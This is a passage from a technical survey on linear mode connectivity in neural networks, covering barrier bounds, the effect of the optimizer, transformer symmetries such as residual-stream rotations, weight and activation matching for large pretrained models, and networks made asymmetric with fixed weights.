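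Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, bounded the barrier on the best path for a single hidden layer. The incoming weights of each neuron must have length at most 1, and the objective includes a penalty on the total size of the outgoing weights. The loss must be convex and change at a limited rate, which holds for the usual loss for yes-or-no classification but not for squared error. The path goes through a smaller reference network:

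1. Merge neurons of the first network whose incoming weights point in nearly the same direction. In a wide layer there must be many of these, and merging them makes some neurons idle.
2. Build the best possible small network out of the idle neurons, whose incoming weights can change freely.
3. Shift the outgoing weights to the small network. With the incoming weights fixed, the objective is convex in the outgoing weights, so it never rises above the higher of its values before and after the shift.
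4. Do the same from the other end, so that both halves of the path meet at the small network.

Baturin proves that if two networks of width m with n ≥ 2 inputs both have an objective at or below a fixed level, a path connects them on which the objective exceeds that level by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n−1)). With one input, four neurons are enough to avoid any rise. The networks do not need to be aligned first, because idle neurons allow the others to change places along the path. In experiments on small data sets, the best path for each of 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons raised the objective by at most 0.0000166. Baturin does not claim that the networks are linearly connected or that SGD would follow such a path.

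### Perfect solutions in separate pieces

Without spare neurons, two low-loss networks may not be connected by any low-loss path, even a curved one, however their neurons are permuted. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of examples with two hidden ReLU neurons, d inputs and no biases. The data consists of d linearly independent input vectors and their negatives, and all 2d correct outputs are positive.

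The simplest interesting case has d = 2. The examples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the correct output is always 1. These two networks are both perfect:

f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|,
g(x) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(−x₁ + x₂) = |x₁ − x₂|.

They agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. For the input (1, 1), f outputs 2 and g outputs 0.

No path of perfect solutions leads from f to g. The first neuron of f has incoming weights (1, 1), and g's neurons have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To become either of these, the neuron must change the sign of one weight, which has to pass through zero. If this is the second weight, the neuron is at that point inactive on both (0, 1) and (0, −1). The other neuron can be active on only one of these two examples, because a ReLU neuron without a bias is never active on both an input and its negative. The network therefore outputs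 0 for at least one example where it should output 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it must reach at least ½ on any path.

In general, each of the two neurons in a perfect solution is active on exactly one example from each of the d opposite pairs, and the other neuron is active on the other example. This gives 2^d patterns, and no path of perfect solutions connects one pattern to another. Solutions with the same pattern differ only in how each neuron is scaled. Swapping the two neurons reverses the whole pattern, so up to permutation the perfect solutions form 2^(d−1) disconnected pieces, or 512 with ten inputs and 20 examples.

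This failure is stronger than the one Ainsworth and colleagues proved, which ruled out only straight lines between two networks. SGD can also reach more than one piece. When d = 2, reversing the sign of x₂ leaves the data set unchanged but turns f into g. With ordinary random initial weights, which are as likely to be positive as negative, training is therefore equally likely to find either kind of solution. This network has no single basin, but it has only two neurons, and the conjecture covers only wide networks.

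Zhang and colleagues used the construction to show that the choice of optimizer can determine which piece training reaches. They compared AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. If AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no single weight exceeds 1/λ in size. For Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For suitable data and strong enough weight decay, the solutions within AdamW's limit all lie in one piece, up to permutation, and those within Muon's limit all lie in a different one. Two solutions from the same optimizer can then be joined without error after a permutation, but an AdamW solution and a Muon solution cannot.

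Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of separation disappears if the hidden layer is wide enough, because the perfect solutions within one optimizer's limit then form a single connected set. For Muon, 4P neurons are enough, where P is the number of different sets of training examples on which a neuron can be active. For AdamW, the required width also depends on the weight decay. The proof for Muon merges neurons that are active on the same examples and have outgoing weights of the same sign, which leaves each network with at most 2P active neurons. It then moves the two networks' active neurons into separate halves of the layer and fades one network out while fading the other in.

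Multiplying both the incoming and outgoing weights of the first network by √(1 − t), and those of the second by √t, makes the output

(1 − t)·f_A(x) + t·f_B(x).

Both networks give the correct answers on the training data, so this average does too. On the straight line between the two networks, the factors would be (1 − t)² and t², and the midpoint would give only half the correct output. P can also be extremely large, because it can grow as fast as the number of examples raised to the power of the data's dimension.

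### The gap to deep networks trained by SGD

No theorem shows that SGD leads deep networks of practical width to solutions that are linearly connected after permuting neurons. The mean-field theorem proves that training produces nearly independent neurons, but only in networks with one hidden layer. The theorem for deep networks assumes independence and requires impossibly large widths, except possibly when the weights have low dimension. Sublevel-set theorems apply to more realistic widths but do not establish linear connectivity.

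The optimal transport proofs also rely on showing that matched neurons become close, so that any neuron interpolated between them behaves like both. Matched neurons do not become close in the deep networks that researchers have measured. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching leaves trained networks far apart even when it nearly removes the barrier, so their connectivity must have another cause.

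Zhou and colleagues' theorem comes nearer to this situation because it applies to deep ReLU networks and does not require the weights to be close. Proving the conjecture this way would require showing that SGD produces networks for which some permutation satisfies the theorem's two conditions, commutativity and a nearly linear ReLU. Ferbach and colleagues instead propose studying how the neurons of a trained deep network depend on one another and extending their proofs to neurons that are only approximately independent.

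## Transformers and symmetries beyond permutation (2023–2026)

Most of the experiments and proofs so far concern fully connected and convolutional networks. Large language models and many image models are transformers. Reordering neurons has lowered the barriers between independently trained transformers but has not removed them. Transformers also have continuous symmetries, such as rotations. Alignment methods that use these symmetries have removed the barrier between small vision transformers and greatly reduced it between some language models with billions of weights.

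### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token it keeps a list of d numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, an ordinary network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. In most designs, a normalization step rescales the list before each part uses it.

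Reordering the hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers doesn't change the model's output, as in any other network. Reordering the attention heads doesn't change it either, because they run in parallel and their outputs are summed.

Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much attention one token pays to another, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information passes between them. If the rows x and y hold the numbers for two tokens, the attention score is

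(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ.

Now multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ. The product in the middle becomes

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so every score stays the same. Value and output matrices have the same freedom, because only their product W_V W_O affects the result.

This symmetry can create barriers that no reordering removes. Suppose a network's only head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3. Choosing M = −1 turns them into −2 and −3, which give the same scores. Halfway between the two versions, both weights are zero, so the head attends equally to every token.

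The residual stream has a symmetry of its own if the normalization step is RMSNorm, which divides a list by the square root of the average of its squared entries. A rotation G does not change the length of a list, so

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G.

If we apply an orthogonal matrix G (a rotation or reflection) after every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and Gᵀ before every matrix that reads from it, the two cancel and the network computes the same function. Hidden neurons lack this symmetry because an activation such as ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the entries first generally changes the result.

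Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. Subtracting an average is linear, so it can move into the weights that write to the residual stream. Any learned scaling factors in the normalization step can move into the weights that read its output. These two changes leave a plain RMSNorm.

| Part | Change that preserves the function | Chosen separately for |
|---|---|---|
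| Feed-forward neurons | reordering | each layer |
| Attention heads | reordering | each layer |
| Query and key | any invertible matrix | each head |
| Value and output | any invertible matrix | each head |
| Residual stream | rotation or reflection | the whole network |

The usual random initial weights do not favor any orientation of the residual stream, so two training runs may well end up with residual streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation. Permutations can undo only a few special rotations.

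### First attempts with permutations

In 2023, Moritz Imfeld and colleagues extended Singh and Jaggi's soft matching to attention heads and residual connections. In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024), Verma and Elbayad used ordinary permutations. They found these by activation matching, scoring each pair of units by the correlation between their activations.

Verma and Elbayad matched attention heads in two stages, because moving features from one head to another would change the network's function. For each possible pair of heads, they found the best matching between the two heads' features, then used the total scores of these matchings to match the heads themselves. They had to use a single permutation for the residual stream across the entire network, since every layer adds to the same vector. They pointed out that this leaves less freedom than in a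 ResNet, whose skip connections usually span only two or three layers.

They tested the method on all ten pairs of five BERT models trained with different initial weights and batch orders. Matching consistently gave lower barriers than plain averaging, both for predicting hidden words and after fine-tuning on language tasks. But Theus, Cabodi and colleagues noted in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) that a barrier remained in both this study and that of Imfeld and colleagues.

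### Rotating the residual stream

Theus and colleagues sorted the symmetries of network parts into four nested classes: permutations, semi-permutations, orthogonal matrices and invertible matrices. A semi-permutation can also split a unit into weighted copies. For example, relu(z) = relu(0.3z) + relu(0.7z), so two neurons can replace one.

They adapted weight matching to transformers by adding a rotation of the residual stream. The best rotation for a given order of heads and neurons minimizes

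‖R_A − R_B G‖²,

where R_A and R_B collect the weights that touch the stream in each network. The singular value decomposition gives the exact solution. To match heads, they compared the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on the invertible matrices inside a head.

Their second method, learned matching, extends Ainsworth and colleagues' learned permutations to include the rotation. It starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts the permutations and the rotation together to lower the loss of mixed networks. Each step uses a random mixing fraction between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the exact midpoint.

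For the vision transformers, this took 5 epochs, while training each network took 150. Theus and colleagues trained these networks with four seeds. Each had six layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of width 256. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. The table shows the barriers in test loss.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
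|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching (Verma and Elbayad) | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching with rotation removed the barrier between the ordinary-width vision transformers. Permutation matching had done this for ResNets only at 32 times the standard width. The language models still had a barrier of 0.41, so perplexity was about 50 percent higher at the worst point on the path than at the endpoints.

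Theus and colleagues also compared the alignments before and after learning. Learning hardly changed the permutations of heads and neurons and mainly adjusted the rotation, usually by less than 45 degrees. This suggests that a better way of finding the rotation from the weights alone could close much of the gap between the two methods.

A variant joined vision transformers of different widths. A rectangular matrix can place the smaller network's stream of 256 numbers inside a stream of 512 without changing what the smaller network computes. The loss still rose near the smaller network, but with learned matching, some mixtures closer to the larger one showed no increase.

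Zhang and colleagues repeated the alignment on GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights, using five data sets and five seeds. Straight lines between aligned models trained with the same optimizer had barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06, so the aligned models are connected by nearly flat paths, though not by straight ones.

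These lines may also not be linear in the original sense. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as rewriting each head in terms of its two products before drawing the line, and averaging products differs from averaging the four matrices. Each head in the vision transformers has 32 dimensions, so its products have rank at most 32. The average of two such products can have rank 64, so a head of the original size cannot always represent it.

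### Pretrained models with billions of weights

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied learned matching to pairs of publicly released models. Most of their language models came from the Pythia family. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a deduplicated version. Li and Shen do not report whether the two had different initial weights, but the pairs had high barriers before alignment. In the small and base vision pairs, one model was first trained on a larger set of images, while the other was trained only on ImageNet.

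Their method, dual learned matching, transforms both networks:

1. Use weight matching to fix the order of heads and neurons and to find a starting rotation.
2. Give each network its own rotation and overall scale for the residual stream, and its own invertible matrices inside each head.
3. Pick a random point on the line, compute the loss there on a batch of data, and adjust the transformations of both networks to lower it.

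Each rotation has the form (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, where Sᵀ = −S. This is orthogonal for every such S, so the adjustments always preserve the network's function. The invertible matrices inside the heads let Li and Shen interpolate linearly between the four matrices directly, without merging them into products.

Any connection reached by transforming both networks could also be reached by transforming only one. Suppose the method rotates A's stream by G_A and B's by G_B. Rotating every network on the line between them by G_Aᵀ does not change what they compute. It returns A to its original position and leaves B rotated by G_B G_Aᵀ, so rotating B alone would have given an equivalent line. The same argument works for the other symmetries. Yet transforming both networks lowered the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 for the base vision transformer and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M. The improvement must come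 from an easier search, so barriers found by a one-sided search can be too high.

The next table gives the barriers before and after dual matching. The last two columns show ImageNet accuracy in percent for the vision transformers (ViT), where higher is better, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText) for the others, where lower is better.

| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Endpoints | Worst point after matching |
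|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 1.11 | 81.4 and 78.7 | 56.1 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8 and 83.0 | 69.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The barriers fell sharply for every pair, but model size alone does not explain how much they fell. Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B are about the same size, yet the remaining barrier is more than eight times as high for OLMo. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training also matter. The two Hugging Face models were trained on different text collections.

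The low barrier figures for language models are probably too favorable. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured the barrier on other text from the same source, whereas the Pythia models were trained on the Pile. The transformations cannot change the endpoints, but they can adapt the networks in between to WikiText. This seems to have happened with Pythia-6.9B, whose perplexity is about 13 at both ends of the path, 9.7 and 9.8 one-tenth of the way in from each end, and 15.7 in the middle. The first dip lowers the loss by about 0.31. Kiss and colleagues also noticed slight improvements near the ends of published interpolation curves for transformers.

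A barrier measured from the ends of the line understates the rise between the two dips. For Pythia-6.9B the barrier is 0.18, but the convexity gap of Juneja and colleagues, which takes in every segment of the line, would be at least 0.48. So the networks in the middle do clearly worse than others on the same line.

Interpolated networks also lost accuracy on other tasks. For Pythia-1B, accuracy on science questions (SciQ) was 83.9 percent for the original model, 35.5 percent for an interpolated network without matching, and 64.4 percent with dual matching. On questions about everyday physical situations (PIQA), where guessing gives 50 percent, the figures were 71.0, 54.4 and 56.4 percent. Li and Shen acknowledge that low barriers on WikiText do not yet imply that a merged model keeps its abilities. They suggest that a longer search might help, since theirs used only hundreds of millions of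 tokens. They also note that the method needs models with compatible architectures, sizes and tokenizers, that some architectures have few usable symmetries, and that the known symmetries may not account for all the misalignment between two models.

### Have researchers found all the symmetries of attention?

For attention alone, theorems largely rule out an unknown symmetry as the cause of a barrier that remains after alignment. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem for attention without position information. Under this theorem, two attention modules that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible matrices inside the heads. The theorem requires full-rank weight matrices and a different query–key product for each head, conditions that hold for almost all weights.

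Transformers also need information about the order of the tokens. Adding a fixed list of numbers to each token, as the original transformer did, leaves these symmetries unchanged. Many recent language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. For tokens at positions m and n, the product in the middle of the score becomes

W_Q R W_Kᵀ,

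where R is a rotation that depends on m − n. After the change of weights from before, this is W_Q M R M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. The two matrices cancel for all positions only if M can trade places with every R. Tran and colleagues proved that this restricts M to separate rotations and rescalings of pairs of coordinates, and that no other symmetries take its place. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free values in M falls from 4,096 to 64.

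Li and Shen's experiments fit this result. Leaving the query–key matrices out of their method raised the barrier from 0.82 to 0.97 for the base vision transformer, which has no rotary encodings, but left it at 0.18 for Pythia-160M, which uses them. Leaving out the value–output matrices, which rotary encodings do not affect, raised the barrier for both models.

Tran and colleagues also tested connectivity with a method that matches weights without using data. It first pairs the attention heads and then finds the best invertible matrices within each pair. In their easier tests, they reinitialized one or more layers of a trained transformer with random weights and retrained only those layers. After matching, these copies were linearly connected in nearly all cases. This is a much weaker test than training whole networks independently, because the frozen layers fix the orientation of the residual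 stream.

When Tran and colleagues instead trained whole transformers from different random weights, the networks were linearly connected only on small data sets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, including WikiText-103, a barrier remained for every seed and head order they tried. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex as data and models grow. A less drastic explanation is that their search was too limited. Their matching procedure does not rotate the residual stream or use the loss, two steps that made a large difference in the experiments of Theus and colleagues. Tran and colleagues also stress that nobody has a complete list of symmetries for a deep transformer or a way to certify that a matching is the best one.

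### Mixture-of-experts models

Some large transformers replace a feed-forward part with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to a token. Tran, Bui and colleagues showed in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) that the gate adds two symmetries. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the output unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every expert's gate score, because the gate depends only on differences between scores. They proved that, apart from special cases, these are the only symmetries of the gate when it uses at least two experts per token. The second symmetry cannot cause a barrier, since the added amount is the same for all experts at every point on the line between two networks.

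Matching therefore needs to find only the order of the experts and then the order of the neurons inside each one. Tran and colleagues compared experts by their gate weights or by sums of products of the experts' weights, which do not depend on the order of the neurons. They inserted randomly initialized experts into vision and language transformers and trained only the experts, using different seeds. After matching, networks with 2 to 16 experts were linearly connected. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, the barriers fell to between 4 and 11 percent of their original height. As with partly retrained attention layers, the rest of the network was the same in both copies, so these results do not show that independently trained mixture-of-experts models share a basin.

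### Does more freedom make success trivial?

Adding symmetries beyond permutation changes the single-basin hypothesis. Permuting neurons gives each network a finite number of equivalent copies, but rotations and invertible matrices give it infinitely many, which can be searched by gradient descent on the loss. A sufficiently flexible search might find a low-loss line between almost any two networks, in which case we would learn little about training from finding one.

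Entezari and colleagues considered permutations because SGD has no preference among them, and left out rescaling because SGD favors balanced weights. By this reasoning, rotations of the residual stream or inside a head belong with permutations, because they keep the overall size of the weights the same. Li and Shen's results support this distinction. For the base vision transformer, rotations inside the heads accounted for nearly all the improvement in the barrier, which was 1.48 without any matrices inside the heads, 0.88 with rotations only and 0.82 with general invertible matrices.

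The search is also constrained. Exact symmetries don't change what either endpoint network computes, so they cannot repair a poor network or retrain a good one. Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" permutations that blend neurons, which often improved the midpoint but change what the aligned network computes. A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 free values, about 1 percent of the roughly 3.1 million weights in the layers of their vision transformers. For Pythia-160M, the rotation and the matrices inside the heads have at most about 1.5 million free values, also about 1 percent of the model's weights, though a million adjustable values can still fit a lot of data.

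Theus and colleagues tested whether this freedom was enough on its own. They ran learned matching with the same symmetries and data, but without first matching the weights. A barrier remained after 15 epochs, whereas it disappeared within one or two when they started from weight matching. So the method depends on a correspondence already visible in the weights, although a longer or better search might also have succeeded without weight matching.

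Weight matching with rotation provides stronger evidence, because it never uses the loss. It lowered the barrier between vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from 1.69 to 0.36, while matching with a permutation of the stream instead of a rotation brought no significant improvement. This is hard to explain unless the two networks have similar structure in different orientations. Experiments on the order of heads and experts also support this explanation. The order chosen from the weights ranked, on average, between second and fifth among the 24 possible orders of four heads or four experts, and a wrong order of experts could be almost as bad as no matching.

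This evidence is missing for large pretrained models. Li and Shen found that weight matching lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M only from 6.28 to 6.04 and raised it for Pythia-410M from 4.99 to 5.65. Almost all of their success therefore came from training the transformations on data. Learned rotations, like learned permutations, might lower a barrier without pairing similar parts.

A useful control would apply the same search to networks that should not match, such as a trained model and one with equally large but scrambled weights. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report such a test. They also align only two networks at a time, so their results concern weak connectivity. They do not test whether one rotation per network could connect a whole group of transformers.

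## Linear connectivity without permuting neurons (2024–2026)

Alignment methods search for a good reordering or rotation, so a barrier may remain only because the search failed to find one. Two newer kinds of experiment avoid the search. One removes permutation symmetry from the architecture. If the symmetry causes the barriers, independently trained networks should then be linearly connected without alignment. The other keeps the symmetry and makes the networks very wide. Both have produced low-loss linear paths between networks without reordering their neurons, but apparently for different reasons.

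### Networks whose neurons cannot trade places

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built "W-asymmetric" networks, in which some of each neuron's incoming weights never change. The weight matrix of a layer is

M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W holds trainable weights, F holds fixed random ones, and M is a table of ones and zeros. Where M is 1 the weight is trainable, and where M is 0 it keeps its value from F. Each neuron has its own randomly chosen set of fixed weights. Suppose neuron 1 always has a weight of 1.4 on input 3, while neuron 2 can learn its weight on that input. Swapping the two neurons would generally give neuron 1 a different weight on input 3, which the architecture does not allow. Networks that are to be averaged share the same M and F and differ only in their trainable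 weights.

Lim and colleagues also tried a different activation, which multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a gate between 0 and 1. Each neuron's gate depends on its own fixed random mixture of all the sums in the layer, so the neurons are again not interchangeable.

The table shows how far the test loss at the midpoint rises above the average of the two endpoints. The graph network sorts computer science papers by subject using their citations. Lim and colleagues matched the graph network's neurons by activations and the image networks' neurons by weights.

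| Network and data | Standard | Standard, matched | Fixed gates | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citations | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The networks with fixed weights had the lowest barriers in every row, without any alignment. The barrier for the ordinary-width ResNet-20 was still substantial and varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Lim and colleagues suggest that matching may have done worse because it missed the best permutation, because other symmetries matter too, or because the fixed weights help in some other way.

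The connected networks are not unusually close together. In the graph networks, fixed weights reduced the average distance between two networks by only about 9 percent. Small ResNets with fixed weights were further apart than standard ones.

### Symmetries that survive on the data

Lim and colleagues proved that no reordering of the neurons preserves the wiring of a fully connected network if each neuron has a different pattern of weights fixed at zero. In practice, however, the fixed weights had to be large to lower the barriers, with a typical value of 1 compared with about 0.03 for a trainable weight.

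In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly. Fully connected networks on MNIST were linearly connected without alignment when the fixed weights had a typical size of 1, but had high barriers when the fixed weights were zero. Activation matching lowered these barriers about as well as it does in standard networks. The neurons had evidently taken on different roles in different runs, although the architecture has no exact permutation symmetry.

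Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to the data. Real inputs do not vary in every possible direction, so a neuron that lacks one pixel as an input can often get the same information from neighboring pixels. Two neurons with different wiring may therefore be able to compute the same functions on all inputs that occur.

Neurons are identifiable if independent training runs consistently give the same feature to the same neuron. Whether this happens depends on each feature's realization cost, which is the smallest L2 norm a neuron's trainable weights can have while the neuron computes that feature on the data. Weight decay and SGD itself both favor small weights, so training should produce the assignment of features to neurons that needs smaller weights.

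For example, suppose the data contains two independent numbers, p and q, and the network receives them as four inputs:

(p, εp, q, εq).

Neuron 1 is connected only to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only to the second and third. Neuron 1 can read p with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 1/ε to read q. For neuron 2, these weights are reversed.

- If ε = 1, each neuron can read either number at the same cost. They are interchangeable on this data despite their different wiring.
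- If ε = 0.1, swapping their roles raises the weights from 1 to 10, so training should usually give p to neuron 1 and q to neuron 2.
- If ε = 0, the swap is impossible.

Large fixed weights can distinguish neurons even when the wiring does not. Suppose two inputs always have the same value p, and each neuron has a fixed weight on one and a trainable weight on the other. The fixed weight is 10 for neuron 1 and −10 for neuron 2. If the network needs the features 11p and −9p, neuron 1 can compute the first and neuron 2 the second with both trainable weights equal to 1, and the squares of those weights add up to 2. If the neurons swapped features, their trainable weights would have to be −19 and 21, and the squares would add up to 802.

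This works less well when a layer has many neurons but its inputs vary in few directions. The fixed parts of the neurons are then crowded together, which makes neurons of the same network hard to tell apart, so some pairs can easily trade places. In the proofs based on optimal transport, by contrast, crowding helped because it gave every neuron a close partner in the other network. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with layers of 64 neurons and artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions. Training accuracy at the midpoint was 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points lower than at the endpoints, respectively, although each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

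Crowding probably also explains a failed experiment by Lim and colleagues, who fixed each neuron's bias instead of some of its weights. For ResNet-20, the barriers were between 3.8 and 10.6, higher than the standard network's 3.3. Each bias is a single number, so many neurons end up with nearly the same fixed value.

Networks with some weights fixed at zero can be linearly connected without permuting neurons. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to compute relu(a + b) from 20 inputs. Each weight had a 15 percent chance of being trainable and was otherwise fixed at zero. Independently trained networks were linearly connected when a and b each appeared in only one input, but had a high barrier between them when each number was copied to ten inputs. Copying the numbers raises the average number of neurons connected to both from about 3 to about 83, so many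 more neurons can take on the same role.

### Other effects of large fixed weights

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that removing permutation symmetry may not be the only reason large fixed weights lower barriers. If a neuron has 512 inputs and 64 of them have fixed weights, then with the typical sizes above, the squares of the fixed weights add up to about 64, and those of the 448 trainable weights to about 0.4. Two such networks therefore have most of their weight in common before training begins, and averaging leaves this common part unchanged.

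The common part can also keep each ReLU in the same state in both networks. Suppose the fixed weights contribute 5 to a neuron's weighted sum, and the trainable weights contribute −2 in network A and 3 in network B. The sums are 3 and 8, both positive, so averaging the two networks' weights gives exactly the average of the neuron's outputs, 5.5. Bürgin and colleagues proved that if the fixed part is much larger than the trainable part, averaging the weights of a ReLU layer nearly averages its outputs on normally distributed inputs.

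An experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that such effects matter. Like Goodfellow and Saxe, they measured the training loss on straight lines from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss fell steadily on all 300 lines for small ResNets with fixed weights, but on only 26 percent of the lines for standard ones. Permutation symmetry is unlikely to explain the difference, because both ends of each line come from the same training run, which doesn't reorder the neurons.

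Large fixed weights also make networks harder to train. Standard ResNets needed an average of 11 epochs to reach 70 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those with the largest and most numerous fixed weights needed up to 72. Across 10,000 small ResNets of each kind, test accuracy averaged 73.8 percent for the standard networks and 64.0 percent for those with fixed weights. Bürgin and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general, because fixed weights strong enough to give each neuron a role also limit the features it can learn.

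Still, large fixed weights cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment with 2, 8 and 32 directions, the fixed weights had the same typical size in each case, but the drop at the midpoint varied greatly. In the experiment with copied inputs, the fixed weights were all zero, and networks connected only when their neurons were easy to tell apart. Both experiments also changed the data, so neither is a perfect control. But together with the success of matching in networks whose fixed weights are zero, they are good evidence that interchangeable neurons cause much of the barrier, at least in small networks.

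### Connection through width alone

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues kept the permutation symmetry and changed only the width. Their widest fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, 16 times the usual 512. They also widened VGG-11 by up to 16 times and ResNet-20 by up to 32 times. The accuracy of the midpoint network rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the endpoints, without permuting any neurons.

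The table shows the barriers at the largest widths, averaged over three pairs of networks. The accuracy barriers are in percentage points.

| Network and data | Accuracy barrier, original order | Accuracy barrier, matched | Loss barrier, original order | Loss barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
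| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Weight matching raised the average barrier in three of the four rows. This may be partly chance, since the barriers varied widely between pairs, and Ito and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that matching tends to lower barriers at every width. Still, matching seems to offer no clear benefit at these widths. The researchers also randomly shuffled the neurons of both networks before averaging them, and the midpoint network remained accurate, so a neuron doesn't need to have the same role as the neuron it is averaged with.

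The literal version of the 2021 conjecture, which would make reordering unnecessary, may thus be roughly true for these very wide networks.

The loss barriers in the table are low only because Ito and colleagues calibrated the outputs by rescaling the final scores. They chose the scaling factor using 20 percent of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without this rescaling, the midpoint network had a clearly higher loss than the endpoints, even where its accuracy was similar.

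Calibration matters because the midpoint network's scores can be too small. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a score of 8 and the others 0. It assigns the correct class a probability of 99.7 percent, for a loss of 0.003. If all the scores shrink by a factor of 8, the correct class still has the highest score, but its probability falls to 23 percent and the loss rises to 1.46. Multiplying the scores by 8 restores the original probability and loss. These networks are not linearly connected by the original definition, which uses the uncalibrated loss.

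### How one network can contain two

Ito and colleagues found that the midpoint of two very wide networks behaves like an ensemble of both. Let H_A and H_B be the features that two networks pass to their next layer, and W_A and W_B the weights of that layer. Suppose the midpoint network's features are c(H_A + H_B) for some number c. Its next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · c(H_A + H_B) = (c/2)(W_A H_A + W_B H_B + W_A H_B + W_B H_A).

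The first two terms are what the original networks compute. The other two apply each network's weights to the other's features. If these cross terms are zero, a condition called reciprocal orthogonality, only the first two remain. If the ReLU also acts almost linearly on their sum, the next layer's features have the same form, with c half as large.

The factor c is ½ after the first layer, because both networks receive the same input, and it halves with every further layer. After four layers, the midpoint network outputs one-sixteenth of the sum of the two networks' scores, or one-eighth of their average. This is the ensemble's output scaled down, so the midpoint network makes the same predictions as the ensemble and needs calibration only for the loss. The fully connected networks showed this steady weakening, but VGG-11 and ResNet-20 did not, presumably because batch normalization restores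 the strength of the signals.

The cross terms become small because a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions of its input. If the input comes from 512 neurons and the layer responds strongly to 20 directions, an unrelated feature vector typically has about 20 percent of its length in those directions. With 8,192 neurons, this falls to 5 percent. Ito and colleagues found that the cross terms shrank as width increased in every layer after the first.

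The ReLU acts almost linearly for a similar reason. In very wide networks, most neurons have weighted sums close to zero, and the few active neurons mostly differ between the two networks. If a neuron's weighted sum is 3 in one network and 0 in the other, relu(3 + 0) equals relu(3) + relu(0).

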